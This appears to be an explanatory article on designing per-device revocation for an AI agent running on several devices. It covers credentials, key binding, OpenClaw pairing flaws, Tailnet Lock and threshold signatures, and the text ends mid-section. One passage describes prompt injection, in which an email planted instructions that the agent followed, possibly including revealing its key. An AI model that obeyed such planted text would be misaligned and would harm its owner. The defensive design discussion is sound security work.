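# AI agents on several devices: revoking each device's authority separately

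## What it means to revoke one device of an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and then carries them out through other software, for instance by sending mail or moving files. An agent may run on several devices at once for the same owner, such as a phone that is always at hand, a home server that stays on overnight, and a rented data-centre machine with the power for long jobs. Each device holds data that lets it act in the owner's name, and a thief who takes the device can do the same. Revoking a device means withdrawing that ability before it would expire on its own. This can be simple to do for one device while the others keep working, but only if the designer kept the devices' permissions separate from the start.

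In this example, an owner's agent runs on five devices: a phone, a laptop, a tablet, a home server and a rented cloud machine. A device (a "node" in the technical literature) is one machine that runs part of the agent and holds its own credential. The agent uses the owner's mail, files, calendar and payments through these devices. The laptop answers most of the mail and pays small invoices. The cloud machine is sorting a year of receipts under a permission that the laptop passed to it at 9:30 a.m. At 10:00 a thief takes the laptop from a café while it is unlocked and running the agent. The owner notices at 10:20.

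### One request, from issuer to verifier

At 9:55, before the theft, the laptop's agent sends an ordinary message. The laptop attaches a credential for mail to the request. A credential is the data a device presents to show its authority, meaning what it can make services do on the owner's behalf. The laptop got this one during setup from an issuer, the party that grants credentials and records their revocation. It contains the owner's identity, the laptop's identity, the permitted actions and an expiry time. A verifier, either the mail service itself or a gateway in front of it, accepts the request if the credential comes from an issuer it trusts, covers sending mail, and has not expired or been revoked. Otherwise, it refuses the request.

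*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, treats an AI agent that calls outside services as one more client application, subject to the same checks as a web or mobile app. Those checks mostly follow OAuth, the common standard for letting a program use a service on a person's behalf without their password. The verifier must decide whether this agent may perform this action for this person at this moment. Revocation changes the answer from yes to no, even if everything else about the request stays the same.

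The mail service can refuse the laptop alone only if it can tell the laptop from the phone. South observes that services often cannot tell even agents from their users, and that the identifier a program receives when it registers with a service is a poor guide to what is running behind it. The white paper proposes a credential with separate identifiers for the person and the agent, so that a service's log records which agent acted and for whom. For an agent on five devices, the credential must also distinguish the devices, because otherwise the mail service can only refuse all five or none.

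Revocation also depends on where access is checked. Larger systems often use one component to intercept requests and another to decide on them, so a revocation has to reach whichever one holds the current decision on the device's access. Agents also often work through intermediaries. Under the Model Context Protocol, a widely used way of connecting language models to tools, the agent presents its credential to a server, which then makes its own request to the calendar or payment service. South notes that this second request often relies on custom arrangements. Refusing the laptop at the server is enough only if the laptop holds no credential that the service accepts directly.

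Many credentials are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds a copy. A key-bound credential works only with a secret key held by one device. The laptop uses that key to sign something new with each request, so a copy of the credential is useless without the key. This makes little difference with the thief in the café, who can use both the credential and the key on an unlocked laptop.

The laptop becomes a compromised device at 10:00, meaning that an attacker controls its keys or software, or that its agent is following an attacker's instructions. The exposure window runs from that moment until the last verifier refuses the device. If the owner revokes the laptop at 10:21 and the slowest service begins refusing it at 10:26, the window is 26 minutes. Nobody knew about the compromise for the first 20 minutes, so faster revocation can shorten only the remaining six. Ariel Parnes, a co-founder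 of the security company Mitiga, made a similar point about stopping agents in general in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, saying that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop and proving afterwards what it did.

### Five acts that are easy to confuse

At 10:20 the owner wants to "cut off the laptop". That phrase could mean any of five operations, which leave quite different things running.

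| Act | What it ends | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking a token | One credential, such as the laptop's mail token | The laptop's access to files, calendar and payments, and often its ability to obtain a new mail token |
| Revoking a device | Every credential of the laptop, and its ability to obtain more | The other four devices, the program on the laptop, and possibly the permission the laptop gave the cloud machine |
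| Revoking a delegation | The cloud machine's permission to read the receipts | The laptop, and whatever authority the cloud machine has directly from the owner |
| Revoking the whole agent | The agent's authority on all five devices | The programs on all five, and any browser session signed in as the owner |
| Stopping a process | The agent program now running on the laptop | All of the laptop's credentials |

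Revoking a single token is not enough when a device is stolen, because devices seldom hold just one. An access token typically lasts minutes or hours, so a device that works for longer needs a way to renew it, usually a longer-lived credential called a refresh token. If the owner revokes only the mail access token at 10:21, the stolen laptop can use its refresh token to get a new one and be back in the mailbox at 10:22. Revoking a single token is the right response when only that token has leaked, for example into a log file, and the device is still secure.

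To revoke the laptop's authority, the issuer needs a separate record of the laptop that lists everything granted to it. South argues that when someone suspects an agent has been compromised, revoking its current credentials is not enough, and the organisation must also delete the agent's identity and pass the deletion on to every connected system. The proposed mechanism is a still-experimental extension of SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across services. In the five-device case, the organisation would delete the laptop's identity and keep the agent's. Permanent deletion is a harsh response when the laptop may only be misplaced, so for doubtful cases a system can offer suspension, a temporary withdrawal that lapses unless someone confirms it.

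A delegation is a grant by which one device or agent passes part of its authority to another. The laptop's 9:30 grant to the cloud machine was legitimate. Suppose that at 10:10 the thief uses the laptop to give a sixth machine, which he owns, permission to read the owner's files. If a revocation reaches only credentials issued to the laptop, the thief's machine can still read the files. A cascade is a revocation that also ends every grant made further down the chain. It would cut off the thief's machine, but it would also stop the cloud machine from sorting the receipts. The section "Deciding which delegated permissions end with the device" discusses that choice.

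Revoking the whole agent blocks the laptop's agent credentials, but it also stops the home server's backups and takes the agent away from the phone just when the owner most needs it to see what the laptop has been doing. It can also leave some access in place. Some agents operate a browser as a person would, and South warns that these bypass the authorization controls built into programming interfaces. If the laptop's agent was using a browser in which the owner had signed in to the bank, the bank treats the agent as the owner. Deleting every agent credential leaves that session open until somebody ends it at the bank.

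Stopping an agent's process does not revoke its authority. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, introduced a product of this general kind in November and describes its first version as control over "AI model access". Cutting off access to the language model halts the agent, which needs the model to choose actions, but does not necessarily stop a thief who copies the agent's tokens and sends requests by hand. Similarly, revoking a laptop's authority does not stop its agent program. The program keeps running, although remote services refuse all its requests, and work it has already submitted may remain in a queue elsewhere ("Stopping work the device has already started").

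### What a service cannot refuse

Every act that withdraws authority depends on a verifier outside the laptop. Such verifiers control access to mail, shared files, calendar and payments, so the owner can end the laptop's use of them without relying on the laptop. No outside verifier controls access to the laptop's own disk, camera and shell (the interface through which a program runs commands). When the agent tries to open a file on the local disk, the laptop's operating system allows or blocks the attempt, so whoever controls the operating system can decide the outcome.

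So after a perfect revocation at 10:26, the thief can still read whatever mail the laptop had stored for offline use and the folders it had copied from the file service. He can switch on the camera. He can also search the disk for secrets separate from the laptop's own credential, such as the home Wi-Fi password or a key the owner may have saved for logging in to the home server. Such a key does not identify the laptop, and the home server will accept it from any machine until the owner replaces it.

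Disk encryption and remote wiping can protect the data on the laptop, but both have limits. Encryption protects a machine that was locked or switched off when it was stolen, and this one was on and unlocked. A remote wipe works only if the laptop receives the instruction and carries it out. The mail service can refuse access without the laptop doing anything, so revocation at the services is the dependable part of the response and the wipe is a useful extra. No later step can recall a file that the thief has copied, which is a reason to keep little on a portable device.

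### Four cases

The example is a case of a lost device. A thief who has the laptop can also use any key stored on it. The owner no longer needs the laptop's authority, so revoking it causes little disruption. The main difficulty is the delay before the owner notices the loss.

If an attacker copies the laptop's credential, and its secret key if there is one, they can send requests from elsewhere while the laptop stays on the desk. The verifier then receives correctly signed requests from two places and has no sure way to tell which sender is genuine. Wiping the laptop or stopping its agent doesn't disable the copy. The owner has to revoke the laptop's identity, which also cuts off the real laptop, and then enrol it again with a new key once it is clear how the old one leaked.

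The third case is an agent steered by malicious text. Somebody emails the owner instructions written for the agent, and the agent follows them. The attacker has neither the laptop nor its key. South traces the weakness to the way people instruct agents. A button click is a clear and recordable sign of what the user wants, whereas an agent has to work out its task from documents, images and forwarded threads. The resulting requests are authentic and come from the right device, so if they fall within its permissions, the verifier has no grounds to refuse them. Detection has to rely on the agent's behaviour. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular, in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, recommends routing an agent's calls through a gateway and watching for sudden spikes in their rate, unusually large data pulls and repeated denials. Revoking the laptop stops the agent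 on that device, but four other devices read the same mailbox, and unless the owner removes the email, the agent on the phone may later follow the same instructions.

A device may be unreachable without being compromised. The home server might lose its connection, or a partition (a network failure that separates some devices or verifiers from the others) might leave it able to reach only the file service in the house. Services that have received notice of a revocation can refuse the server whether or not the server has received it too. A service cut off along with the server may not have received the notice. It then has to either fail closed, refusing requests whose authority it cannot confirm, or fail open and accept them. The section "Revoking a device when the network is down" covers how far a revocation can take effect in these cases.

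### Two requirements

When an owner revokes one device, the others must keep working. After the laptop is revoked, the phone can still read the calendar and the home server can still run its backup, without a new sign-in on either. A system fails this test if two devices share a credential, or if the phone gets its authority only from the laptop and revoking the laptop also revokes the phone. An owner who knows that revoking the laptop will break the other devices will hesitate, which leaves more time for someone to misuse the laptop's access.

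The other requirement is that no single device can take control of the system. Between 10:00 and 10:20, the thief has a laptop that is still authorized, and the owner suspects nothing. If any device may revoke any other, the thief can use the laptop to revoke all the others. If any device may enrol new ones, he can add his own and no longer needs the laptop. The thief should be able to misuse only the laptop's own permissions, and only until revocation takes effect.

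These requirements conflict over how much power to give a single device. If the phone can revoke the laptop by itself, the owner can act quickly when only the phone is at hand, but a thief who takes the phone gains the same power. One possible solution is a quorum, the number of devices that must agree before an action takes effect, written k of n. With a quorum of 2 of 4, any two of the remaining devices could remove the laptop, but no single device could. This protects against one compromised device but delays revocation until the owner finds a second trustworthy one.

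The "kill switches" discussed in 2026 are mostly meant to stop an AI system altogether, not to revoke one device. U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a House bill that would bind large AI companies, and it was still in committee in late November according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its narrowest measure is to suspend "an account, user, or use pattern", so five devices on one account would ordinarily be cut off together. A Senate bill, whose fast-track passage Rand Paul blocked in September according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), also concerns a switch in the model. Commercial products can be more selective. CrowdStrike offers to keep an agent from relaunching on a chosen host or group of hosts. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can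 stop rogue agents* lists rivals that disable individual agents, though disabling an agent is different from revoking one of the five devices on which it runs.

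## Giving each device its own keys and permissions

Copying one mail service key to all five of an agent's devices is the quickest way to set them up, but the service then cannot block a stolen laptop without also blocking the other four devices. Putting a new key on those four before cancelling the old one avoids interrupting them, but the thief keeps access until the last of them has the new key.

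Teams that share keys for AI models face the same problem on a larger scale. In October 2026 OpenCode, the maker of a popular coding agent, confirmed a breach of Console, a service that stores a team's keys for models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, the security firm Safeguard told affected teams to replace each exposed key everywhere they used it, including build systems, production applications and members' own machines. Thieves also use malware to collect credentials directly from devices. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) reported that logs from this malware contain AI session tokens and keys that a thief can reuse without passing the login checks.

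### The Salesloft Drift theft

Separate credentials give little protection if they are all stored in one place. Drift is an AI chat agent for company websites, and its maker, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens for customers' accounts at other services. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then reached Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens.

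From August 8 to 18, the intruder used those tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts, which store companies' sales and support records. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the main aim was to find more credentials, such as Amazon keys and passwords, in the exported records. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google's threat analysts knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

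On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for Drift, so each customer's administrator had to reconnect it. Eight days later, Google confirmed that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Google revoked those tokens too, and Larsen and colleagues advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Salesloft could not revoke the keys that some customers had created themselves at other services, so those customers had to revoke them at each service.

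Many customers lost service whether or not the intruder had used their token. Salesloft took Drift offline from September 5 to 16, which removed the chatbot from customers' websites. Salesforce also disconnected Salesloft's separate sales product, although Clari/Salesloft reported evidence only of limited reconnaissance there. Users of that product could still make calls and send mail, but their records stopped synchronising with Salesforce.

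The owner of five devices can repeat this mistake by letting the home server keep copies of the other four devices' credentials. An intruder on the server would then have all five sets, and the owner would have to revoke them all, so each device should store only its own credentials.

A switch meant to revoke everything is still useful when nobody knows which credentials have leaked, but it can also interrupt legitimate access and may miss some credentials. Buildkite's *Revoke OAuth access for your organization* describes such a switch for customers of its software-building service. The switch stops every affected integration, including the administrator's own, until users authorise each one again, but it does not end browser sessions or revoke personal access tokens.

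### Enrolling a device

Suppose the owner has just bought the tablet and wants the agent on it to read the calendar. Enrolment takes four steps.

1. The tablet creates a key pair. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and gives out the public key, which can only check them. The private key never leaves the tablet, so neither the issuer nor another device has a copy to lose.
2. The tablet sends the issuer its public key, its name and the permissions it wants. The issuer asks the owner to confirm the request on a device that is already enrolled.
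3. The issuer sends the tablet a random number to sign, which shows that the tablet has the private key. It then grants a narrow role, in this case reading the calendar, through a credential that works only with that key.
4. The issuer records the tablet's public key and role, every credential it has issued to the tablet, and who approved the request and when. To revoke the tablet later, the issuer looks up this record and ends everything listed in it.

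The confirmation is the easiest step for an attacker to abuse, because he can send his own request and hope the owner approves it. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Clicking 'Allow' on a Google and Microsoft permission screens could give hackers*, reported an FBI warning that approving such a request could give attackers access to an entire account. The confirmation screen should therefore name the device, list the permissions and show a short code for the owner to compare with one on the tablet.

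A narrow role limits the damage if the owner makes a mistake or the credential leaks. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into Context.ai, whose office tool an employee of the hosting company Vercel had used. Apparently with a stolen OAuth token, the attacker entered Vercel's Google Workspace. The attacker then took over the employee's account and reached some of Vercel's internal systems. By contrast, a thief with the tablet's credential could read the calendar but not use the mail service.

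### What key binding stops

The mail service needs a way to check that the sender of the credential in step 3 has the right private key. Two internet standards describe how to do this for OAuth tokens.

*RFC 9449*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, defines a method called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). When the laptop asks for a token, it attaches a signed statement, called a proof, that includes its public key. The issuer ties the token to that key, for instance by putting a fingerprint of the key inside the token. For every later request, the laptop signs a new proof containing the web address, the type of request, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The service checks the signature, compares the public key with the one tied to the token, and refuses old proofs.

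A thief who copies only the token cannot sign a proof. If he also copies a proof, he can resend the same kind of request to the same address until the proof gets too old, usually within seconds or minutes. A service that records each proof's identifier can reject reused proofs. The proof does not cover the content of the message, so DPoP relies on the encrypted connection to protect that content.

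*RFC 8705*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, has the service check a device's key when the connection opens. In an ordinary secure web connection, only the server presents a certificate, a file that contains its public key. In mutual TLS, the device also presents a certificate and proves that it has the matching private key. The service accepts a token only over a connection that uses the certificate tied to that token. Each device can create its own certificate, so the owner does not need to run a certificate authority.

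Mutual TLS has no separate proof for a thief to copy, but it can be awkward to deploy. Browsers tend to interrupt the user with a certificate menu. When a device changes its certificate, its old access tokens stop working and it has to request new ones. If a gateway in front of the mail service ends the encrypted connection, it must pass the certificate details to the service securely, and the standard doesn't specify how.

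Either method works only as long as the private key stays secret. If the laptop keeps the key in an ordinary file, malware can copy the file along with the token. Secure hardware, such as a security chip, keeps the key from being copied by signing without releasing it. But malware on the laptop can still use the chip to sign. Fett and colleagues note that an attacker in this position can create new proofs as long as the device is online and use them from their own machine.

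Switching the laptop off stops it from signing new proofs, but an attacker who controlled it for ten minutes could already have made it sign proofs dated next week and copied them along with the token. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that the service chose. For services that don't require this, the standard recommends short-lived access tokens, because a proof made for one token does not work with the next. The section "Getting a revocation to every service: expiry, lookup and notification" discusses how long tokens should last.

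An attacker running code on the laptop may also try to obtain new tokens tied to his own key, because those tokens would keep working after he lost access to the laptop. An issuer with a record of each device can prevent this by tying the laptop's tokens only to the key enrolled for that laptop.

| What the attacker has | Bearer token | Key-bound, with the key in a file | Key-bound, with the key in secure hardware |
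|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the token | Can use it anywhere | Cannot use it | Cannot use it |
| A copy of the laptop's unencrypted disk | Can use the token anywhere | Can use the token anywhere | Cannot use the token |
| Malware on the laptop, or the unlocked laptop itself | Can use the token anywhere | Can use the token anywhere | Can use the token while the laptop is online, or later with proofs signed in advance |
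| An email whose instructions the agent follows | Can misuse the agent's permissions | Can misuse the agent's permissions | Can misuse the agent's permissions |

Key binding would have protected Drift's customers only if Drift had kept the private keys somewhere the intruder could not reach. It also does not protect against the malicious email in the table's last row.

Such an email could also instruct the agent to reveal its key. In *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) propose keeping keys in a "wallet", a separate program that signs requests for the agent without ever showing the key to the language model, so the model cannot reveal it. They do not try to cover every attack on the wallet itself, and they acknowledge that some risk of theft remains. The wallet would also sign a harmful request if the agent's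 permissions allowed it, so those permissions still have to be narrow.

### How OpenClaw pairs devices

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that an owner can run across several devices. A central program called the gateway keeps the list of devices and passes commands to them, so it acts as both issuer and verifier. (The next section covers the risk of relying on one gateway.) A device can be a node, which offers commands the agent can use, such as running a program, or an operator, which controls the agent, or both. An operator's permissions, called scopes, determine whether it may, for example, approve other devices or administer the whole system.

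In OpenClaw, each device has an identity derived from its own key pair and receives its own token for each role. When a device connects, it normally signs a fresh random value from the gateway. The gateway can therefore distinguish a user's laptop from their phone and revoke only the laptop's tokens.

OpenClaw's *Node pairing* describes two approvals for a new node. The owner first admits the device, in response to a request that expires after five minutes, and then approves the commands the device offers. An operator needs the pairing and write scopes to approve an ordinary command, and the pairing and admin scopes to approve one that can run programs. If the device later offers more commands, they stay blocked until an operator approves them. Since version 2026.3.31, admitting a device alone no longer makes its commands available.

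Older releases also kept a separate list of nodes with its own tokens, which OpenClaw had to clear when somebody removed a device. The current release keeps both approvals in one record, which makes revocation more dependable because an entry the owner meant to delete can't remain in a second list.

The gateway can also approve devices automatically, which in some cases makes it easier for a removed device to regain access. By default, it automatically approves a new device if the connection appears to come from the gateway's own machine. A connection forwarded through SSH, the standard tool for logging in to another computer, also appears to come from that machine. OpenClaw treats this as safe because someone with ordinary SSH access could already read the gateway's shared secret, a password that can also be used to connect.

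Suppose the gateway runs on the home server and the stolen laptop has a saved SSH key for that server. After the owner removes the laptop from the gateway, the thief can create a new key pair, connect through SSH and enrol as a new device without anyone's approval. Turning off automatic local approval would trigger a prompt, but a thief with a full login could still read the shared secret. The owner also has to delete the laptop's SSH key from the server.

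By default, when a new node connects from a private network address, the gateway tries to log in to it over SSH and read its identity. If the key matches the request, the gateway approves the device and its first set of commands. This shows that the gateway can log in to the machine, but not that the machine is free of malware. A compromised machine that the owner had removed could therefore create a new key and pass the same check. To prevent that, the owner can turn off the check or remove the machine from the gateway's trusted hosts.

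An owner can also admit new nodes automatically from a trusted range of network addresses, although the nodes' commands still need approval. For all three shortcuts, OpenClaw records how each device was admitted. After a compromise, the owner can use those records to find devices that no person approved.

### Who may rotate or revoke a token

In OpenClaw, an operator needs the pairing scope to rotate (replace) or revoke any token, and also needs the admin scope if the token belongs to a node. A paired device without the admin scope can manage only its own operator token. A thief can therefore use the laptop to revoke every device's tokens if it has the admin scope, but otherwise cannot revoke the phone's.

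When a token is rotated, the gateway includes the new token in its reply only if the device is replacing its own token and has already used the old one to connect. An administrator who rotates another device's token does not see the replacement, so a compromised administrator device cannot collect other devices' tokens by rotating them.

Removing a device can leave part of its access in place. If a stolen laptop is both a node and an operator, OpenClaw's command for removing a node takes away only the node role. The laptop can no longer offer commands to the agent, but the thief can still control the agent as an operator. The owner must also revoke the operator token or delete the whole device record.

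The issuer has to check a device's permissions again whenever it replaces the device's token. In every OpenClaw version before 2026.4.8, for example, rotating a token could produce one with roles or scopes that nobody had approved during pairing, according to GitLab's *GHSA-whf9-3hcx-gq54* (April 9, 2026). The advisory rates the flaw as medium severity, with a score of 6.2 out of 10 that assumes an attacker with local access.

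OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.4.8, and its current rules limit every new token to the roles in the device's pairing record. The advisory's only instruction is to upgrade. An owner who rotated tokens on an older version should also compare each device's current permissions with those they approved, in case a token issued before the upgrade is still active.

### Permissions for the five devices

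The table gives one possible set of permissions for the example. A dagger (†) marks an entry that makes a later revocation harder.

| Device | Private key | Access to services | Power over other devices | Other secrets stored on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Secure hardware | Mail and calendar | Approves new devices † | None |
| Laptop | Secure hardware | Mail, files, calendar and small payments | Lets the cloud machine read the receipts † | SSH key for the home server † |
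| Tablet | Secure hardware | Calendar, read only | None | None |
| Home server | File on disk | Files, for backups | None | Backup password that the cloud machine also uses † |
| Cloud machine | File on a rented disk | Receipts, read only, through the laptop's grant † | None | Backup password that the home server also uses † |

If a thief takes the phone, the owner has to check every device the phone approved after the theft, and needs another trusted device to approve a replacement. Because the laptop granted the cloud machine its access, the owner also has to decide whether revoking the laptop's access should revoke the cloud machine's too. The owner could avoid that decision by having the issuer grant the cloud machine access directly.

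Revoking a device leaves the SSH key and the backup password working. If the owner creates the SSH key for the laptop alone, the server can delete it without locking out any other device. The owner also needs to replace the backup password with a separate one for each machine, or revoking one machine's access will interrupt the other's.

A private key kept in a file is easier to steal but no harder to revoke, because the issuer can refuse the key wherever the copies are. The tablet's authority is the easiest to revoke because the issuer only has to end the credentials in one record, and the other four devices keep working.

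## Keeping one compromised device from controlling the others

Separate keys and narrow permissions limit what a thief can do with the laptop's own credentials, but they do not help if he can use the laptop to take over the phone or the home server. He can try to enrol a machine of his own, widen the laptop's role, send commands to the other devices, or find their keys on the laptop.

### Closing the routes between devices

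If a thief uses a stolen laptop to enrol another machine, that machine may stay connected after the owner revokes the laptop. OSV's *CVE-2026-42426* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a flaw in OpenClaw that could allow this. Before version 2026.4.8, a device with only the general write permission could approve a new node, although OpenClaw meant to require the narrower pairing permission. To prevent this, a designer should make enrolment a separate permission, give it to as few devices as possible, and require a second approver if the system controls anything valuable.

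The thief may instead be able to give the laptop more permissions. OpenClaw fixed three flaws of this kind in 2026. According to OSV's *GHSA-553v-f69r-656j*, anyone with the gateway's shared secret could connect as a new, unapproved device and choose their own operator permissions. OSV's *CVE-2026-35639* (2026) describes how a device that could approve pairing requests could approve broader permissions than it held, up to full administration, and an attacker could use those to run programs on the nodes. According to Corgea's *OpenClaw*, an approved node could reconnect with a longer list of commands, including ones that run programs, without a new approval.

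To keep a compromised device from gaining more authority, the issuer should set each device's permissions from the issuer's own record of approvals, regardless of what the device requests. No device should be able to grant or approve permissions beyond its own.

An attacker who takes over a device that is allowed to command others can control them without exploiting a software flaw. In March 2026, attackers broke into the Microsoft systems of Stryker, a maker of medical equipment. UC Today's *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices* reported that they used Intune, a service for managing a company's computers and phones that includes wiping as a normal function. A week later, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, advised organisations to limit which devices each administrator can act on, and to require a second administrator's approval for wipes, scripts and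 role changes. Applied to the five devices, this advice would mean that each one accepts only a short list of commands from the others, and that no device can wipe another by itself.

The last route from one device to the others is a store of their keys, as in the Drift theft. Even if each device holds only its own key, it is harder to decide where to keep the issuer's signing key, because that key can create credentials for every device. The layout determines where the signing key is kept and what an attacker gains by stealing it.

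### Three layouts

In the simplest layout, the home server runs a gateway that enrols devices, issues their credentials and passes commands between them. An intruder on the home server can therefore enrol machines, grant them any role, command all the devices and lock the owner out, whereas one on the cloud machine can read the receipts and little else. This layout's advantage is that the owner has only one record to change when revoking a device.

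A layout of equal devices has no gateway to attack, but each device has to check the others' permissions itself. *GUARDTs* (Kuessner, Mogk and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for data that several devices copy and edit. Every permission is a signed grant that refers to the grant it came from. Before a device accepts a change, it follows these references back to the first device and checks that no grant gives more permission than the one it came from. Several compromised devices working together therefore gain no permissions beyond those they already have.

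The exception is the device that started the system, because it begins with full permissions over all the data. If the owner set everything up from the stolen laptop, the thief would get those permissions. The design also covers only the data that the devices share. An outside mail or payment service cannot accept these grants unless its operator adds support for them, so the owner would still need an issuer that the service recognises.

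The third layout keeps the gateway but removes its power to admit devices. Tailscale's *Tailnet Lock white paper* describes a deployed example. Tailscale sells software that connects a customer's devices in a private network, and its coordination server tells each device the public keys of the others. An intruder on that server could add their own key and read or send traffic as a member of the network. With Tailnet Lock, the customer chooses two to 20 of their devices as signers. Every device then refuses to connect to a new device unless a signer has signed the new device's key. Tailscale says the feature is stable and ready for production use.

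An intruder on the coordination server can still break connections, for example by withholding keys or sending out a policy that denies all access. The lock also does not cover the rules on which devices may reach which others, so the intruder could probably loosen those rules for a stolen laptop that is already a member.

The signing devices are now the better target because one signature is enough to admit a device. Tailscale's *Tailnet Lock* documentation warns that an attacker who compromises a signing device can obtain its key. The attacker could then admit their own machines and remove all the other signers. Those signers can undo this by signing a replacement history together if their keys have more combined weight than the stolen one. If all keys have equal weight, the owner needs at least three signers in total to be sure of outvoting one stolen key.

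The lock has two other weak points. A new device accepts the first list of signers it receives from the coordination server, so the owner should compare that list across devices. Setting up the lock also produces ten passwords, any one of which can turn it off for the whole network, so a thief who finds one in a file on the laptop can disable the lock without a signing key.

The table compares the layouts in a case where the owner set up the equal devices from the phone and the third layout's signers are the phone, laptop and tablet.

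| What the attacker takes | Central gateway | Equal devices | Gateway with outside signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud machine | Can read the receipts | Can read the receipts and give others that access | Can read the receipts |
| Phone | Can approve new machines, with no more permissions than the phone has | Controls all the shared data | Can admit machines and remove signers until the other signers outvote it |
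| Home server | Controls all five devices | Can read and change the files, and give others that access | Can cut connections and change access rules, but cannot admit a machine |

For a household or small team, the third layout is probably the best tradeoff. It keeps a single place to manage devices, but an attacker who controls only that place can't add a device. Its remaining weakness is that a single signer can admit a device.

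### Splitting a signing key among devices

To remove that weakness, the system can require signatures from k devices. A verifier that the owner controls can check k separate signatures. An outside service that expects one signature needs a threshold signature, which several devices produce together without any of them ever holding the complete key.

*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), also known as RFC 9591, specifies one such method. The following example uses a quorum of 3 of 5, with tiny numbers so that the arithmetic is easy to check.

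1. The secret key is a number, say 7. A setup program picks a random curve that has the value 7 at x = 0. For a quorum of three, the curve is a parabola, such as f(x) = 7 + 2x + 3x². The phone receives f(1) = 12, the laptop f(2) = 23, the tablet f(3) = 40, the home server f(4) = 63 and the cloud machine f(5) = 92. These values are the key shares. The matching public key is available to everyone.
2. Suppose the phone, tablet and home server are going to sign. Each picks two secret random numbers for this signature only, called nonces. It sends public values calculated from them to a coordinator, which can be any machine.
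3. The coordinator sends all three devices the message and the full list of public values. Each device checks the message and calculates a partial signature, z = d + eρ + λsc. Here d and e are its nonces and s is its key share. The number c comes from the message, the public key and the combined public values. The number ρ ties the nonces to this message and this group of signers, and λ is a weight that depends only on which devices are signing.
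4. The coordinator adds the three partial signatures. The total, together with the combined public value of the nonces, is the finished signature.

The shares, each multiplied by its weight, add up to the key. The weights for the phone, tablet and home server are 2, −2 and 1, and 2 × 12 − 2 × 40 + 63 = 7. The finished signature therefore has the same form as one made with the whole key, although no device ever calculated the number 7. A verifier checks it against the public key in the usual way. Existing software for Ed25519, a common signature method, can check the signatures that one version of FROST produces.

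Two devices cannot produce a valid signature. For the phone and tablet alone, the weights are 1.5 and −0.5, and the result is −2, so the verifier rejects the signature. A thief also cannot work out the missing share from the two he has. The curve 10 − 2x + 4x² also passes through 12 at x = 1 and 40 at x = 3, but it would make the key 10. FROST does this arithmetic with remainders after division by a very large prime number, so two shares fit every possible key equally well. The thief would have to calculate the key from the public key, which is infeasible on ordinary computers. FROST does not protect against a future quantum computer that could do this calculation.

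Connolly and colleagues state that an attacker cannot forge a signature even if he controls the coordinator and k − 1 signers. This holds only under certain conditions:

- The setup must be safe. If one device creates the curve and hands out the shares, it knows the whole key until it deletes it, and malware on that device could copy it. The devices can avoid this by generating the shares jointly.
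- No device may use a nonce twice, because other participants could exploit the repetition to recover the secret key.
- Each device must check what it signs. If the phone and tablet sign any message they receive, a thief with the laptop can ask them to approve his own machine.

A compromised signer can still delay a signature by sending a false partial signature or none at all. The coordinator can test each partial signature, identify the false one and start again with another device, but it has to set a time limit for devices that don't respond. The finished signature looks the same whichever three devices took part, so the owner needs a separate log of which devices signed. Removing a device from the group also requires dealing with its old share, which the section "Replacing shared secrets and readmitting a device" covers.

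Three devices can sign without the owner's knowledge. *ChainIT Transaction Truth* (2026), a design for payments by organisations and their agents, treats approval and signing as separate requirements. A company may need two officers to approve a transfer while a different number of machines hold the key shares, and the payment goes through only if it meets both requirements.

### Which acts need a quorum

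A quorum makes sense for rare acts that are hard to undo, and for acts that change who has power. On the five devices, these include enrolling a device, widening a role, adding a signer, changing the size of the quorum and wiping another device. *ChainIT Transaction Truth* requires a new decision, and human or quorum approval where the rules call for it, before an agent pays someone new, changes a payment's destination, exceeds the permitted amount or uses an irreversible payment method.

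*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), a survey of agents that handle digital money, includes a sample configuration with similar limits. It requires approval from two of three signers: a hardware wallet, a device with a share of the key, and a human backup. It also caps each transaction at $10,000 and each day's total at $50,000. Without the daily cap, a thief could split one large payment into many small ones. The owner's laptop could pay small invoices alone under much lower transaction and daily caps.

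Everyday work would become impractical under the same rule. If the laptop answers 40 messages a day under a 3-of-5 quorum, two other devices have to approve each one, for a total of 80 approvals a day. The home server could not back up files at night unless two other devices were awake. The owner could let devices approve such requests automatically, but automatic approval with no real check adds delay and little security. Revocation is a harder case, because the owner wants it to be quick but difficult to abuse (see "Deciding which devices may revoke others").

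### Choosing the size of the quorum

Suppose each device has a 5% chance of compromise over some period, independent of the others. All five stay safe with probability 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so there is a 22.6% chance that an attacker gets at least one. If any single device can enrol others, that is also his chance of getting control of membership. The chance that he gets three or more is much smaller:

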